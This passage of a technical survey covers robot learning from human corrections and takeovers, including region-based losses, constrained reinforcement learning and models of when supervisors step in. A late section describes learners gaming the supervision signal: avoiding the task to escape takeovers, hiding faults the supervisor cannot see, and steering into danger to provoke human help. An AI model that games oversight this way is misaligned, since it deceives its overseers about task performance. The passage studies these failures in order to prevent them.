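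In the example, the rejected action is $(0, 0)$ and the human's action is $(4, 0)$. With $r = 0.5$, the region is a circle of radius 2 around $(4, 0)$. It contains the best action, $(4, 1)$, and excludes moving 10 centimetres to the right, which the pair loss would allow.

Sometimes the supervisor only indicates a direction, for instance by pushing a joystick up to mean "higher than that". The size of the push doesn't show how far the arm should go, so a ball would be too specific. CLIC instead uses a half-space, which in two dimensions is everything on one side of a straight line. It can also narrow this region to a cone around the direction of the hint. The line has to be close enough to the learner's action. If it is one centimetre above that action and the arm needed to go up by only half a centimetre, the region excludes the correct action.

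### Overlapping regions

The region around one correction still contains many poor actions, but more corrections in the same situation narrow it. A plot can show this, with movement to the right on the horizontal axis and movement up on the vertical axis, both in centimetres.

1. The first correction gives the circle of radius 2 around $(4, 0)$. On the vertical line through 4, it runs from $-2$ to 2.
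2. After some training, the arm proposes $(4, -1.5)$, which is inside the circle but too low. The supervisor moves it to $(4, 1.5)$, slightly too high. The distance between the two actions is 3, so the new circle has a radius of 1.5. It runs from 0 to 3 on the same line, and the two circles overlap in a lens about 3 centimetres wide and 2 high.
3. The arm then proposes $(4, 0.2)$ and the supervisor pushes the joystick up. If the dividing line is at a height of 0.5, it cuts off the bottom of the lens. What remains runs from 0.5 to 2 and still contains $(4, 1)$.

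The supervisor never demonstrated the best action, but all three regions contain it. Two corrections rarely happen in exactly the same state, so in practice the regions combine because the network tends to choose similar actions in similar states.

*Beyond Behavior Cloning* gives conditions under which the regions converge to the best action, or to several if they are equally good. They can't converge to the best action if a region excludes it. The formula for the ball makes this more likely as the learner improves, because smaller corrections get smaller radii while the supervisor's hand is no steadier. Suppose the supervisor's hand is typically off by 1 centimetre. With $r = 0.5$, a 4-centimetre correction gets a radius of 2 centimetres, which easily covers that error. A 1.5-centimetre correction gets a radius of 0.75 centimetres, and the best action may well be outside it. A minimum radius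 would be a simple safeguard.

### Training on a region

CLIC trains the policy to put as much probability as possible inside the region. It first builds a target distribution by shifting the current policy's probability towards actions in the region. Training then moves the policy closer to this target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

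Suppose the policy puts 20 per cent of its probability in the region. With a strict yes-or-no test of membership, the target multiplies the probability of every action inside by 5 and sets the rest to zero. The divergence is then $\log 5$, or about 1.61. In general the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{set}} = -\log \pi_\theta\big(a \in \mathcal{A}(a_L,a_H) \mid s\big).$$

The loss falls to 0.11 when 90 per cent of the policy's probability is inside the region, and to zero when all of it is. The loss doesn't depend on how the policy divides its probability within the region, so the policy can keep whatever it already does well there.

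This loss rises whenever probability moves out of the region, regardless of where it goes, whereas the pair loss can fall even as the human's action becomes less likely.

The loss also works when the supervisor passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. These corrections give two regions that don't overlap. If both sides are equally common, a policy that outputs a distribution minimises the summed loss by putting half its probability in each region. The distribution needs two separate peaks, so it can't be a single bell curve.

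*Beyond Behavior Cloning* tested CLIC on four simulated tasks with several kinds of feedback. With accurate corrections, it did about as well as copying methods, as expected, since an accurate correction is a good target. With noisy corrections, it kept performing well while the other methods got worse. Ranking the two actions alone was too weak a signal to train the same kind of policy. CLIC also learned from directional hints and from partial feedback, where the supervisor corrects only some parts of the action. A region can leave the uncorrected parts unconstrained, whereas copying needs a target for them. On a real robot, for example, someone taught a ball-catching task by correcting either the arm's motion or the hand's.

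The versions of CLIC for complicated behaviour use energy-based models, which assign a score to each action and turn the scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues say these models are hard to train stably and hard to combine with plans of several actions. Their method, SDP, applies the idea of a region around the correction to diffusion policies. Each step of a plan gets its own ball, and a plan is in the region only if every step is inside its ball.

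The loss requires a probability that diffusion policies don't readily provide. SDP instead lets the policy generate plans as usual, reflects any that fall outside the region back into it, and trains the policy to reproduce the resulting plans. Li and colleagues found that this improved performance in several manipulation tasks, most clearly with noisy data.

SDP can also use ordinary demonstrations, which have no rejected action. The program generates one at a distance of 1 from the demonstrated action. Only the distance affects the ball, so every demonstrated action gets the same tolerance. Sagheb and Losey (2025) take a related approach to imperfect demonstrations, such as those of an air hockey player who sometimes misses the puck. Their method can alter the demonstrated actions within a set to try to imitate what the person meant to do.

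### A limit that depends on the person's consistency

CLIC sets the size of a region from the length of the correction, which is at best a rough guide to how reliable the correction is. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates reliability from how much people's actions vary. In 20 demonstrations of one task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, people picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied a lot in the parts that required precision.

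Their method, SiLRI, combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. The robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing the task and loses 0.05 for every other step. A network fits a bell curve to the human's actions in each state, with a mean $\mu_H(s)$ and a spread $\sigma_H(s)$. The policy should then earn as much reward as possible while staying near the human's mean:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\pi(s) - \mu_H(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma_H(s) \;\text{ in every state.}$$

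The policy has to stay close to what people do where they act consistently, but it can rely more on what it has learned from the reward where they don't.

#### The multiplier in a small example

Neural networks can't easily enforce a strict limit, so SiLRI uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable price for exceeding the limit. Suppose the action is a single number $a$. The reward favours $a = 3$, with a loss of $(a-3)^2$ for missing it. The human's mean is 1, and the squared distance from it must not exceed 1. The *Lagrangian* puts both parts into one expression:

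$$L(a, \lambda) = (a-3)^2 + \lambda\,\big[(a-1)^2 - 1\big], \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first sets the action to $(3+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which minimises $L$ for the current $\lambda$. The second raises $\lambda$ if that action breaks the limit and lowers $\lambda$ if the action is strictly within it.

| Price $\lambda$ | Best action | Squared distance from the human | Next change in price |
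|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | up |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.78 | up |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | down |

The penalty weight settles at 1, where the action is as close to 3 as the limit allows. If people were less consistent and the limit were 4, the action 3 would be allowed and the penalty weight would stay at zero.

SiLRI learns a separate price $\lambda(s)$ for each state with a small network. With $V$ for the estimated future reward, the policy minimises

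$$\frac{-V(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\mu_H(s)\|^2}{1+\lambda(s)}.$$

The division keeps a large Lagrange multiplier from producing enormous updates. The multiplier network also learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others, because the multiplier can otherwise grow without limit while the policy is still breaking the constraint. In a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1, so the robot mostly imitated at first. The average later settled around 0.3, which gave the reward more influence.

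The limit in SiLRI's training loss differs slightly from the one in its formal problem. The loss compares the *squared* distance from the human's mean with $6\sigma_H + 0.1$, where $\sigma_H$ is averaged over the six dimensions of movement. With an average spread of 0.02, the policy may be 0.47 away from that mean, on a scale where each dimension runs from $-1$ to 1. With a spread of 0.1, it may be 0.84 away. A fivefold increase in spread therefore less than doubles the allowed distance, and the policy has some freedom even when the person is perfectly consistent.

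#### Results

Zhao, Jin and colleagues compared SiLRI with HG-DAgger and two reinforcement learning systems that use human takeovers. HIL-SERL mixes human and robot data without an imitation loss, and ConRFT fine-tunes a pretrained model with an imitation loss of fixed weight. In each cell below, the first number is the success rate in per cent under normal conditions, and the second is the rate when someone moved the object during the run. Each rate comes from 15 trials.

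| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93 / 7 | 93 / 33 | 100 / 47 | 100 / 93 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53 / 27 | 27 / 20 | 47 / 27 | 67 / 47 |
| Hanging the knot | 53 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 53 |
| Picking up a spoon | 87 / 27 | 47 / 27 | 87 / 60 | 87 / 80 |

HG-DAgger did well in the first ten minutes of training, often better than the reinforcement learning methods. On the knot task it then got worse as clumsy corrections accumulated, and its success rate during training dropped to 40 per cent. SiLRI reached a stable 100 per cent after an hour. It needed at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach a 90 per cent success rate.

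An ablation on the bin task tested the adjustable weight on imitation. With a constant weight of 0.5, the robot at first learned as fast as with the full method, but its performance later fell when poor corrections entered the data. Without imitation, it reached about the same performance as the full method but took 13 minutes longer. So imitation mainly saved time, and reducing its influence later prevented the corrections from limiting the robot's performance. The ablation covered only one task and one constant weight, though.

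### A separate tolerance for each dimension

SiLRI has one limit per state, but a person can be precise in one respect and careless in another. Someone plugging in a charger may line it up the same way every time while holding it at a different angle. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that corrections to a robot arm plugging in a phone charger had about three times as large a spread in the most variable of the arm's seven joints as in the most consistent one.

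BEE starts with a pretrained vision-language-action model that stays fixed. This model proposes an action $\tilde a$, and a small policy learns to adjust it. A separate *correction model* looks at the state and the proposal, and predicts how a person would change the proposal, with a mean change $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each dimension $i$. The predicted corrected action is $\hat a_i = \tilde a_i + \mu_i$. BEE then limits the average squared distance from it, measured in units of the spread:

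$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions, and the limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.3 in the charging task. Within this limit, the policy is trained to maximize reward, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal. A multiplier for each state enforces the limit, as in SiLRI.

Suppose an action has only two dimensions, alignment and angle. The pretrained model proposes $(0, 0)$, and the correction model predicts that a person would change it to $(0.4, 0.1)$. People are more consistent about alignment, with a spread of 0.2, than about angle, with a spread of 0.6.

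| Action | Alignment term | Angle term | $\rho$ | Within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.4, 0.1)$, the predicted correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| $(0.6, 0.1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| $(0.4, 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | yes |
| $(0.5, 0.4)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| $(0, 0)$, the original proposal | 4 | 0.03 | 2.01 | no |

The allowed region is an ellipse that extends 0.15 either way in alignment and 0.46 in angle, so changing the alignment by 0.2 breaks the limit, but changing the angle by 0.4 doesn't. A circle would be too loose in alignment or too tight in angle.

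If the correction model is accurate, the squared distance of real human corrections from its prediction averages one variance in each dimension, so their average $\rho$ is 1. The limit of 0.3 therefore requires the policy to stay closer to the prediction than people usually do.

This is useful when the variation is noise, but it can fail when people have two good options. Suppose half swerve 0.5 to the left of an obstacle and half 0.5 to the right. The bell curve has its mean straight ahead and a spread of 0.5. In one dimension, a limit of 0.3 lets the policy move only 0.27 to either side, so it rules out both swerves and allows a collision. Giving the correction model the proposal helps if people tend to swerve to the side the robot was already heading for. CLIC's separate regions handle this case more naturally.

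Because $\rho$ is an average, it also doesn't cap the error in any single dimension. An action in the charging task is a plan of ten steps with 16 numbers each. If 159 of the 160 numbers matched the prediction exactly, the last one could be almost seven spreads away.

#### Tests on four tasks

Zhao, Yan and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways of improving the same pretrained model. Like BEE, RLT trains a small policy on top of the model, but during a takeover it stores the human's action in place of the model's proposal. DSRL searches for random inputs that make the model produce better actions, and can't use corrections. All methods had the same total number of robot runs. The table shows success rates in per cent, followed by the share of training steps under human control.

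| Task | Pretrained model | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Hanging up a snack bag | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 17.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 65.3 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Mean | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 | 49.0 | 30.5 |

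BEE's mean success rate was 91.2 per cent, compared with 57.5 for RLT and 42.1 for DSRL. Nearly half of its lead over RLT comes from the snack bag task. The result on the bowl task is less clear, because BEE and RLT both varied by more than 13 percentage points between rounds of 20 trials, and BEE needed slightly more human control. RLT also caught up with BEE on the charger task, reaching 96.7 per cent after about three times as much online data. The charger and cloth figures cover only the final, delicate phase of each task.

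The comparison with DSRL shows that corrections help, but not that BEE's constraint does. An ablation is more informative about the constraint. When Zhao, Yan and colleagues replaced the separate tolerances with one limit per state, success on the charger stayed the same, but on the snack bag it fell far below the full method and the robot needed more human control. Training the policy directly on the raw corrections was worse still, and a correction model that didn't see the robot's proposal did worst on the snack bag. A correction is a change to a particular proposal, so without seeing that proposal the model can't distinguish disagreement between people about the right action from differences in what the robot proposed.

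Copying corrections can harm a policy that is already good. On the charger task, imitating them with DAgger reduced the pretrained model's success rate from 90 to 63 per cent. SiLRI never succeeded on either of the two tasks used to test it, but little can be concluded about its constraint from this, because SiLRI had to learn a policy from scratch in a few dozen runs, while BEE started from a pretrained model.

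### What happens to the steps without a takeover

Spencer and colleagues learn the acceptable region from both the corrections and the driving between takeovers. CLIC, SiLRI and BEE use only the corrections, and their regions are estimates of where a good action lies, given that the correction may be imprecise.

CLIC does not use steps without feedback. SDP is even more selective. It stores a plan only if the person was in control for its entire length, so a takeover shorter than one plan adds nothing to the training data.

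SiLRI and BEE keep the robot's own steps, but use them to learn which actions lead to reward. The reward encourages the robot to improve on behaviour that the supervisor already accepts, whereas EIL's main objective does not. SiLRI finished some tasks, including inserting a USB plug, faster than the people who taught it. But both methods need someone to define and check success. In SiLRI, a program detects when a task is finished, and the operator corrects its mistakes. In three of BEE's tasks, the operator presses a button when the robot is done.

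BEE's correction model learns only from takeovers, but half of each training batch comes from a record of all online steps, including many that nobody corrected. For those steps, the model still predicts a correction and the constraint pulls the policy towards it, even though the supervisor saw what the robot did and left it alone. Zhao, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse. EIL's "acceptable" labels could help if they applied to the action the robot carried out and not to the pretrained model's proposal, which the supervisor never saw the robot carry out.

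Zhao, Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that richer intervention signals could implicitly limit the robot's exploration in SiLRI. Their instructions to operators would have to change first. The first time the robot goes badly off course, the operator is supposed to let it continue until time runs out, so that it learns from the failure. The operator is supposed to step in earlier only after it has happened again in the same place, starting with the next run. The instructions would have to change because EIL would label that whole first failure acceptable.

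## Checking that the supervisor behaves as the method assumes

EIL's labels are correct if the supervisor applies one standard consistently, takes over as soon as the learner falls below it, and then steers well. Real supervisors do none of these things perfectly, and each kind of lapse causes different errors in the labels.

### A fixed standard

Even a perfectly consistent supervisor has to decide how strict to be. In their simulator, Spencer and colleagues varied the limit at which the supervising program took over, from −1 to 1 on the program's own cost scale, and compared the learners after 200 steps. An intermediate limit worked best. A strict program used more expert steps and stopped the learner before it could make varied mistakes, while a lax one gave too few corrections to learn from. EIL also applies the label "acceptable" to nearly every bad step that a lax program allows.

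Spencer and colleagues conclude that a supervisor who can be patient should intervene less. Li and colleagues found the opposite in MetaDrive, where one person tried two styles of supervision. Rare, long takeovers led to a success rate of 40 per cent, while frequent, short ones led to 83 per cent. Their method learns the person's preferences only from takeovers, so rare takeovers can hurt it more than they would hurt Expert Intervention Learning. They also ran the rare-takeover version only once.

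Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, report the same comparison for an extended version of that method. Their success rate with rare takeovers is also 39.7 per cent, and the other figures are almost the same. Two separate runs with human supervisors would be unlikely to match so closely, so it seems safer to count the two results as one.

The simulator test shows which fixed limit works best, but people's standards change, for instance as they come to trust the learner. Suppose a supervisor at first takes over whenever the car comes within 50 centimetres of a wall, and later only within 30. Driving at 40 centimetres is then labelled unacceptable in the early rounds and acceptable in the later ones, and EIL keeps both sets of labels. With a margin of 1, the best score for such driving depends only on which label is more common. If there are 200 unacceptable labels from the early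 rounds and 150 acceptable ones from the later rounds, the car will keep avoiding driving that the supervisor no longer minds. Recording the supervisor's standard in each round helps, because the program can then drop outdated labels.

#### An erratic judge

On the video-game race track, Spencer and colleagues used a neural network as the supervisor, which decided when to take over and then drove. It often scored similar-looking situations very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger initially learned from fewer samples than DAgger but then stopped improving, and the outcome of training depended heavily on the starting weights. Spencer and colleagues see this as a sign of how a novice supervisor might affect the method.

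The cause of this ceiling is not obvious, because the learner could represent the supervisor's standard. Its eight features came from the supervising network's hidden layer, and its 27 adjustable numbers correspond one-to-one to those in the network's output layer, so some setting of them would reproduce the supervisor's scores exactly.

Labeling a window of steps before each takeover as bad may have added wrong labels. If the scores jump from one moment to the next, the steps just before a takeover may have been well within the limit. But HG-DAgger doesn't use those steps, and it stopped improving too. Both methods also copied an imperfect driver, and Spencer and colleagues name poor driving alongside inconsistency as a possible cause. Their experiment didn't include a more consistent judge for comparison, so it can't separate the two causes.

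### Takeovers that follow lost progress

The most direct evidence on when people take over comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues, who recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. The participants already knew how to operate a robot remotely. They supervised 24 training runs, watching two camera views and taking control with a 3D mouse.

As described earlier, takeovers depended less on the quality of the robot's current action than on its recent progress. The researchers therefore built a model of the supervisor on progress, which they measured with the value estimates of a reference policy trained for each task:

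$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}), \qquad P(\text{takeover at step } t) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } \Delta_t \ge \delta, \\ \alpha & \text{if } \Delta_t < \delta. \end{cases}$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state under the reference policy, $\Delta_t$ is the progress over the last $k$ steps, and $\delta$ is the least progress the supervisor expects. The probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow for chance. One setting had to fit all the people and tasks, and the best was $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$.

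Because the threshold is negative, the robot has to lose ground to meet it, not just stall. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 0.99, a state $n$ steps from success has a value of about $0.99^n$. A fall from 0.80 to 0.64 within nine steps therefore takes the robot from about 22 steps away from success to about 44, as might happen if it knocked the object out of reach. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the trigger as stalled progress, and their example runs do show takeovers after plateaus, but the fitted rule mainly detects setbacks.

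They tested three rules on recordings that were not used for fitting. Precision is the percentage of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the percentage of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4 | 44.9 |
| Recent progress | 17.5 | 60.6 |

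The progress rule did best, but more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. The quality of the current action also predicted takeovers better than guessing. Most of the variation in takeover timing remains unexplained.

The progress rule worked better as a stand-in for people in comparisons of learning methods. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and Teegavarapu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with programs that followed each rule. The six methods ranked in the same order under the progress-based program as under the people. There are 720 possible orders, so this is unlikely to be luck. A program that judged single actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people. The supervising programs in EIL's simulator and in the simulated tests of RLIF also judged single actions, so the rankings from those tests may not hold for human supervisors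 either.

Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If the instructions told them to do this, the study's result partly reflects the instructions. But *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), in which people supervised a robot exploring an area, supports the same conclusion. Novices waited for clear signs such as the robot stopping, and an experienced participant reported giving it time to explore before stepping in over its inefficient route. Waiting does little harm in tasks like these. A person in a car heading for a wall can't wait, so EIL's assumption is probably closer to the truth there.

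#### What this does to the labels

Suppose a robot arm hovers over a can for 10 steps and then grasps it, with no takeover. In another run, it hovers in the same place for 50 steps before the supervisor takes over. With a 15-step window, the first run gives 10 acceptable labels for hovering, and the second gives 35 acceptable and 15 unacceptable ones. Three quarters of the labels are acceptable, so with a margin of 1, the best single score for hovering is safely on the acceptable side. A more patient supervisor makes this worse, because a longer wait adds acceptable labels but no unacceptable ones.

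To fix this, the designer can add a feature that counts the steps since the arm last made progress, so that the score can separate early hovering from late hovering. If the score is linear and shares its weights across actions, the feature must also depend on the action. The count alone is the same for every action available at that moment, so it adds the same penalty to each and doesn't change which one the arm chooses. The designer could, for example, multiply the count by how little each plan would move the arm, so that the penalty for hovering grows the longer the arm hovers.

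A sudden setback is easier for EIL. If the arm knocks the can away and the supervisor takes over within nine steps, a 15-step window includes the mistake and a few steps that were fine.

### Corrections of mixed quality

EIL's imitation loss requires the supervisor's action to score better than every alternative. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this by estimating how many steps the task would still take after each human action, then dividing by the estimate for the best available action. The ratio averaged 3.16 during takeovers and 1.91 in ordinary human demonstrations. The robot moved further from completing the task in 30 per cent of the stretches under human control.

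The human's action was still better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. But by the same estimate, the constraint that ranks the human's action above the robot's was wrong, or made no difference, in the remaining 30 to 48 per cent.

These figures may understate how well the supervisors did. The reference values come from a robot policy that solves the task in its own way, and they are probably less reliable in positions that only people get into. A person who backs away to get a better grip also scores poorly for a few steps, even if the new grip works.

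At the states where people had taken over, their corrections also usually differed from the action the robot's final policy preferred, and the reference values favoured the policy's action. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that both were valid strategies, such as grasping from the left or from the right. This is a problem for EIL because the robot's accepted steps support one strategy while the imitation loss pulls the policy towards the other.

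People may also make corrections that suit an emergency but would be bad habits. Li and colleagues' supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing down, and the trained car then drove slowly and yielded often at intersections. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, also treats takeover recordings as mixed in quality, because such a complex body is hard to operate remotely.

It also matters when a correction starts. *TimelyDAgger* describes a drawer-opening test in which the expert took over at six fixed points. The policy's later performance depended on when the expert took over, even though the amount of expert data was the same.

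#### Corrections as suggestions

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. It trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task and a small bonus for each step under human control. As takeovers become rarer, these steps make up less of the data, so the bonus has less influence. A weak imitation loss speeds up early learning, and a separate value estimate keeps the bonus from spreading to the mistakes before a takeover.

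Q-OIL's success rates on three real-robot tasks were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort. It also improved a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The comparison method used the same corrections without the bonus.

| Task | Success without bonus (%) | Success with Q-OIL (%) | Human control without bonus (%) | Human control with Q-OIL (%) |
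|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0 | 50 | 25.2 | 18.1 |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30 | 70 | 23.8 | 10.7 |

The first task had 30 test trials and the second only 10. In simulation, HG-DAgger was competitive when a perfect expert gave the corrections, so the advantage over it depends on imperfect corrections. EIL can't simply adopt this remedy because it has no task reward to outweigh a poor correction.

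### What silence can mean

Suppose one stretch of driving in ten is bad, and an attentive supervisor stops 95 per cent of the bad stretches and none of the good ones. Then only 0.6 per cent of the stretches the supervisor leaves alone are bad. If the supervisor looks away 40 per cent of the time, they stop only 57 per cent of the bad stretches, and 4.6 per cent of the stretches they leave alone are bad. That share is still low, but 43 per cent of all the bad driving, which the learner most needs to avoid, now counts as acceptable.

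Inattention is only one reason a supervisor may fail to intervene when they should. Zhu and colleagues also saw supervisors react too late or wait to see whether the car would recover. The recordings can help distinguish these reasons.

| Reason for silence | Is "acceptable" the right label? | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | The supervisor also accepts the driving on replay |
| Inattention | Only by luck | Obvious faults pass as easily as subtle ones |
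| Late reaction | Not just before a takeover | The delay is similar each time |
| Tolerance | Yes, by a low standard | Small faults pass and serious ones do not |
| Waiting for recovery | Not if the car fails to recover | The delay is longer for slow, mild faults |

A longer window or an unlabelled gap can correct for a steady delay in taking over, but not for inattention, which may last for minutes and end without a takeover. The program should leave periods of inattention unlabelled. Tolerance of clumsy driving is more a decision about what the robot is for than a labelling error. But if the supervisor tolerates it only because taking over is a nuisance, the "acceptable" labels set a lower standard than anyone wants.

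### A probability instead of a rule

EIL assumes that the supervisor always takes over outside the acceptable region and never inside it. Model-based Intervention Learning (*MILE*; Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead uses a model of the supervisor to estimate the probability of a takeover in each state. The supervisor has to decide before the robot acts, so this probability depends on what they *expect* the robot to do.

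Let $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the supervisor would choose action $a$, and let $\hat\pi$ describe what they expect from the robot. The number $c$ stands for the effort of taking over. Then

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_H}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[\log \pi_H(a \mid s) - \log \pi_H(a' \mid s)\big] - c\Big)\Big].$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The model assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often, so a difference between log-probabilities equals a difference in value. The supervisor is therefore likely to take over when their own action seems better than the robot's expected action by clearly more than $c$.

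Suppose a car can brake or carry on, and the supervisor would brake with probability 0.9. The table gives the probability of a takeover.

| What the supervisor expects | Easy takeover ($c = 1$) | Laborious takeover ($c = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| The car will carry on | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| The car will brake | 0.14 | 0.001 |

When taking over is easy, a supervisor who expects the car to brake is 4.6 times as likely not to intervene as one who expects it to carry on. When taking over is laborious, the ratio is only 1.2, so the absence of a takeover is almost no evidence of what the supervisor expects. EIL would apply the same "acceptable" label in both cases.

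The supervisor's policy $\pi_H$ and expectations $\hat\pi$ are both unknown. Training uses the learner's own policy in place of $\pi_H$, since that policy should end up acting like the supervisor, and fits a second network to represent $\hat\pi$. It gives equal weight to two losses. One penalises wrong predictions, at every step, of whether a takeover happened, and the other is an ordinary imitation loss on the corrections.

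This makes approval a weaker signal than in EIL. If the supervisor stays silent where the model predicted a takeover, training can move the policy towards the behaviour the supervisor expected. It can also change the model's estimate of what they expected, which may leave the policy unchanged. In the version for continuous actions, neither loss includes the action the robot carried out.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks with 15 runs of data each, and it came first or tied for first in every task. In a longer test on two of the tasks, it matched the supervising program within 10 rounds and then surpassed it. However, the simulated supervisor used MILE's formula to decide when to take over, which gave MILE an advantage over the other methods.

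The real-robot test is better evidence. A robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and its initial policy could not do it. MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three recordings each, while HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius made little progress. In a separate study with 10 people on the same task, MILE predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained only to classify them. It also beat a rule that always predicted no takeover and was right 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

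None of these tests included EIL, so they don't show how much the probability adds to a hard threshold. In practice, $c$ doesn't measure effort either. The researchers had to adjust it to the scale of the log-probabilities, which varies between tasks, so it ranged from 3 to 150. MILE also assumes that people predict the robot accurately and decide from the current state alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge both limits, and Teegavarapu and colleagues' results on recent progress suggest that the second matters. MILE added recent states to the input, but these cover only the last few steps.

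### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A perfectly consistent and attentive supervisor can still give the learner the wrong incentive. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor who stopped it only if it came down too fast near the ground. The spacecraft trained with RLIF, whose only training signal is a penalty for takeovers, learned to stay away from the ground.

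To explain this, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting slightly less. The possible descriptions form a many-sided solid. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the visits, so the policies with the lowest rate make up a face, edge or corner of the solid. Only one policy remains if the supervisor stops every action except the best one, but if the supervisor stops just one bad action in one state, the face is very large and includes policies that never attempt the task.

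The remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a policy that already encodes some information about the task, for instance from demonstrations. It penalises both takeovers and departures from that policy, so among policies that avoid takeovers, it favours those closest to the starting policy. In the landing task, the policy trained with RIFT learned to land.

A penalty for takeovers can make doing nothing the best option. The reward is never above zero, so a car that stands still and draws no takeover already has the highest possible value. This may be why the learner given a fixed penalty stayed at its starting point in a test by Li and colleagues. They instead suspect mistimed takeovers, though both explanations could be true. By the time a person steps in, the learner may already be correcting its mistake, and the penalty then falls on the right action.

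Faults that the supervisor can't see have a similar effect. Suppose someone supervises a delivery robot through its front camera, and its rear wheels clip the kerb on tight turns. Those turns never lead to a takeover. A learner that clips the kerb has the same takeover rate as one that turns properly, and may look better because it finishes sooner.

### Provoking takeovers

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and provoke takeovers, as Peng and colleagues found when they rewarded human actions. Huang and colleagues explain that the learned values then reflect how well the learner and the human do together. Driving towards the edge of the road gets a high value because a person will step in. A car that learns this relies on help it won't have when it drives alone.

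Li and colleagues had already seen this when they removed the part of their method that discourages takeovers. The car drove straight towards the edge of the road and never reached its destination in testing. Huang and colleagues report the same behaviour and a success rate of 2 per cent. Both groups prevent it by applying the angle-based penalty described earlier to the first step of each takeover.

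This problem has little effect on EIL. EIL's score ignores what happens next, so good human driving after a takeover can't make the mistake before it look better. EIL also labels the steps before the takeover as unacceptable, which worsens their score. The imitation loss only compares actions within one state. If every available plan is close to the wall, that closeness cancels out, and the comparison gives the car no reason to drive near the wall.

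EIL is more exposed to policies that avoid takeovers without doing the task. A stationary car is labelled acceptable for as long as the supervisor tolerates it, and so is a robot that clips the kerb. But EIL encourages such behaviour less strongly than a takeover penalty does. An acceptable label only requires a score of at most $B$. Standing still doesn't have to score better than driving, so corrections and demonstrations can still rank driving first.

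The danger grows if someone chooses the final policy by counting takeovers, because that favours policies whose faults the supervisor is less likely to notice. Spencer and colleagues could not have observed a tendency to stand still in their race-track game, because the car had constant acceleration and no brakes.

### Checks before training on the labels

The first check is whether the supervisor judges the same situation consistently. An experimenter can show them 100 short clips of the learner's driving, including close calls, ask whether they would take over in each, and repeat the test a few days later with the clips in a different order. If they change their answer on 20 clips, and the errors on the two days are independent, about 11 per cent of their answers are wrong by their own standard. Repeating some of the clips late in training shows whether that standard has changed.

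Clips don't test attention, because people watch more carefully when they know a question is coming. An experimenter can test it by introducing known faults during ordinary supervision, in simulation or at low speed on a closed track. A small steering error at random moments is enough. The experimenter records how many faults the supervisor catches and how long each takeover takes. If the supervisor catches 27 of 30, the estimated rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 73 and 98 per cent. The faults should span a whole session, since attention is likely to fade towards the end, and should include some that the supervisor's view might hide, such as a wheel that clips the kerb.

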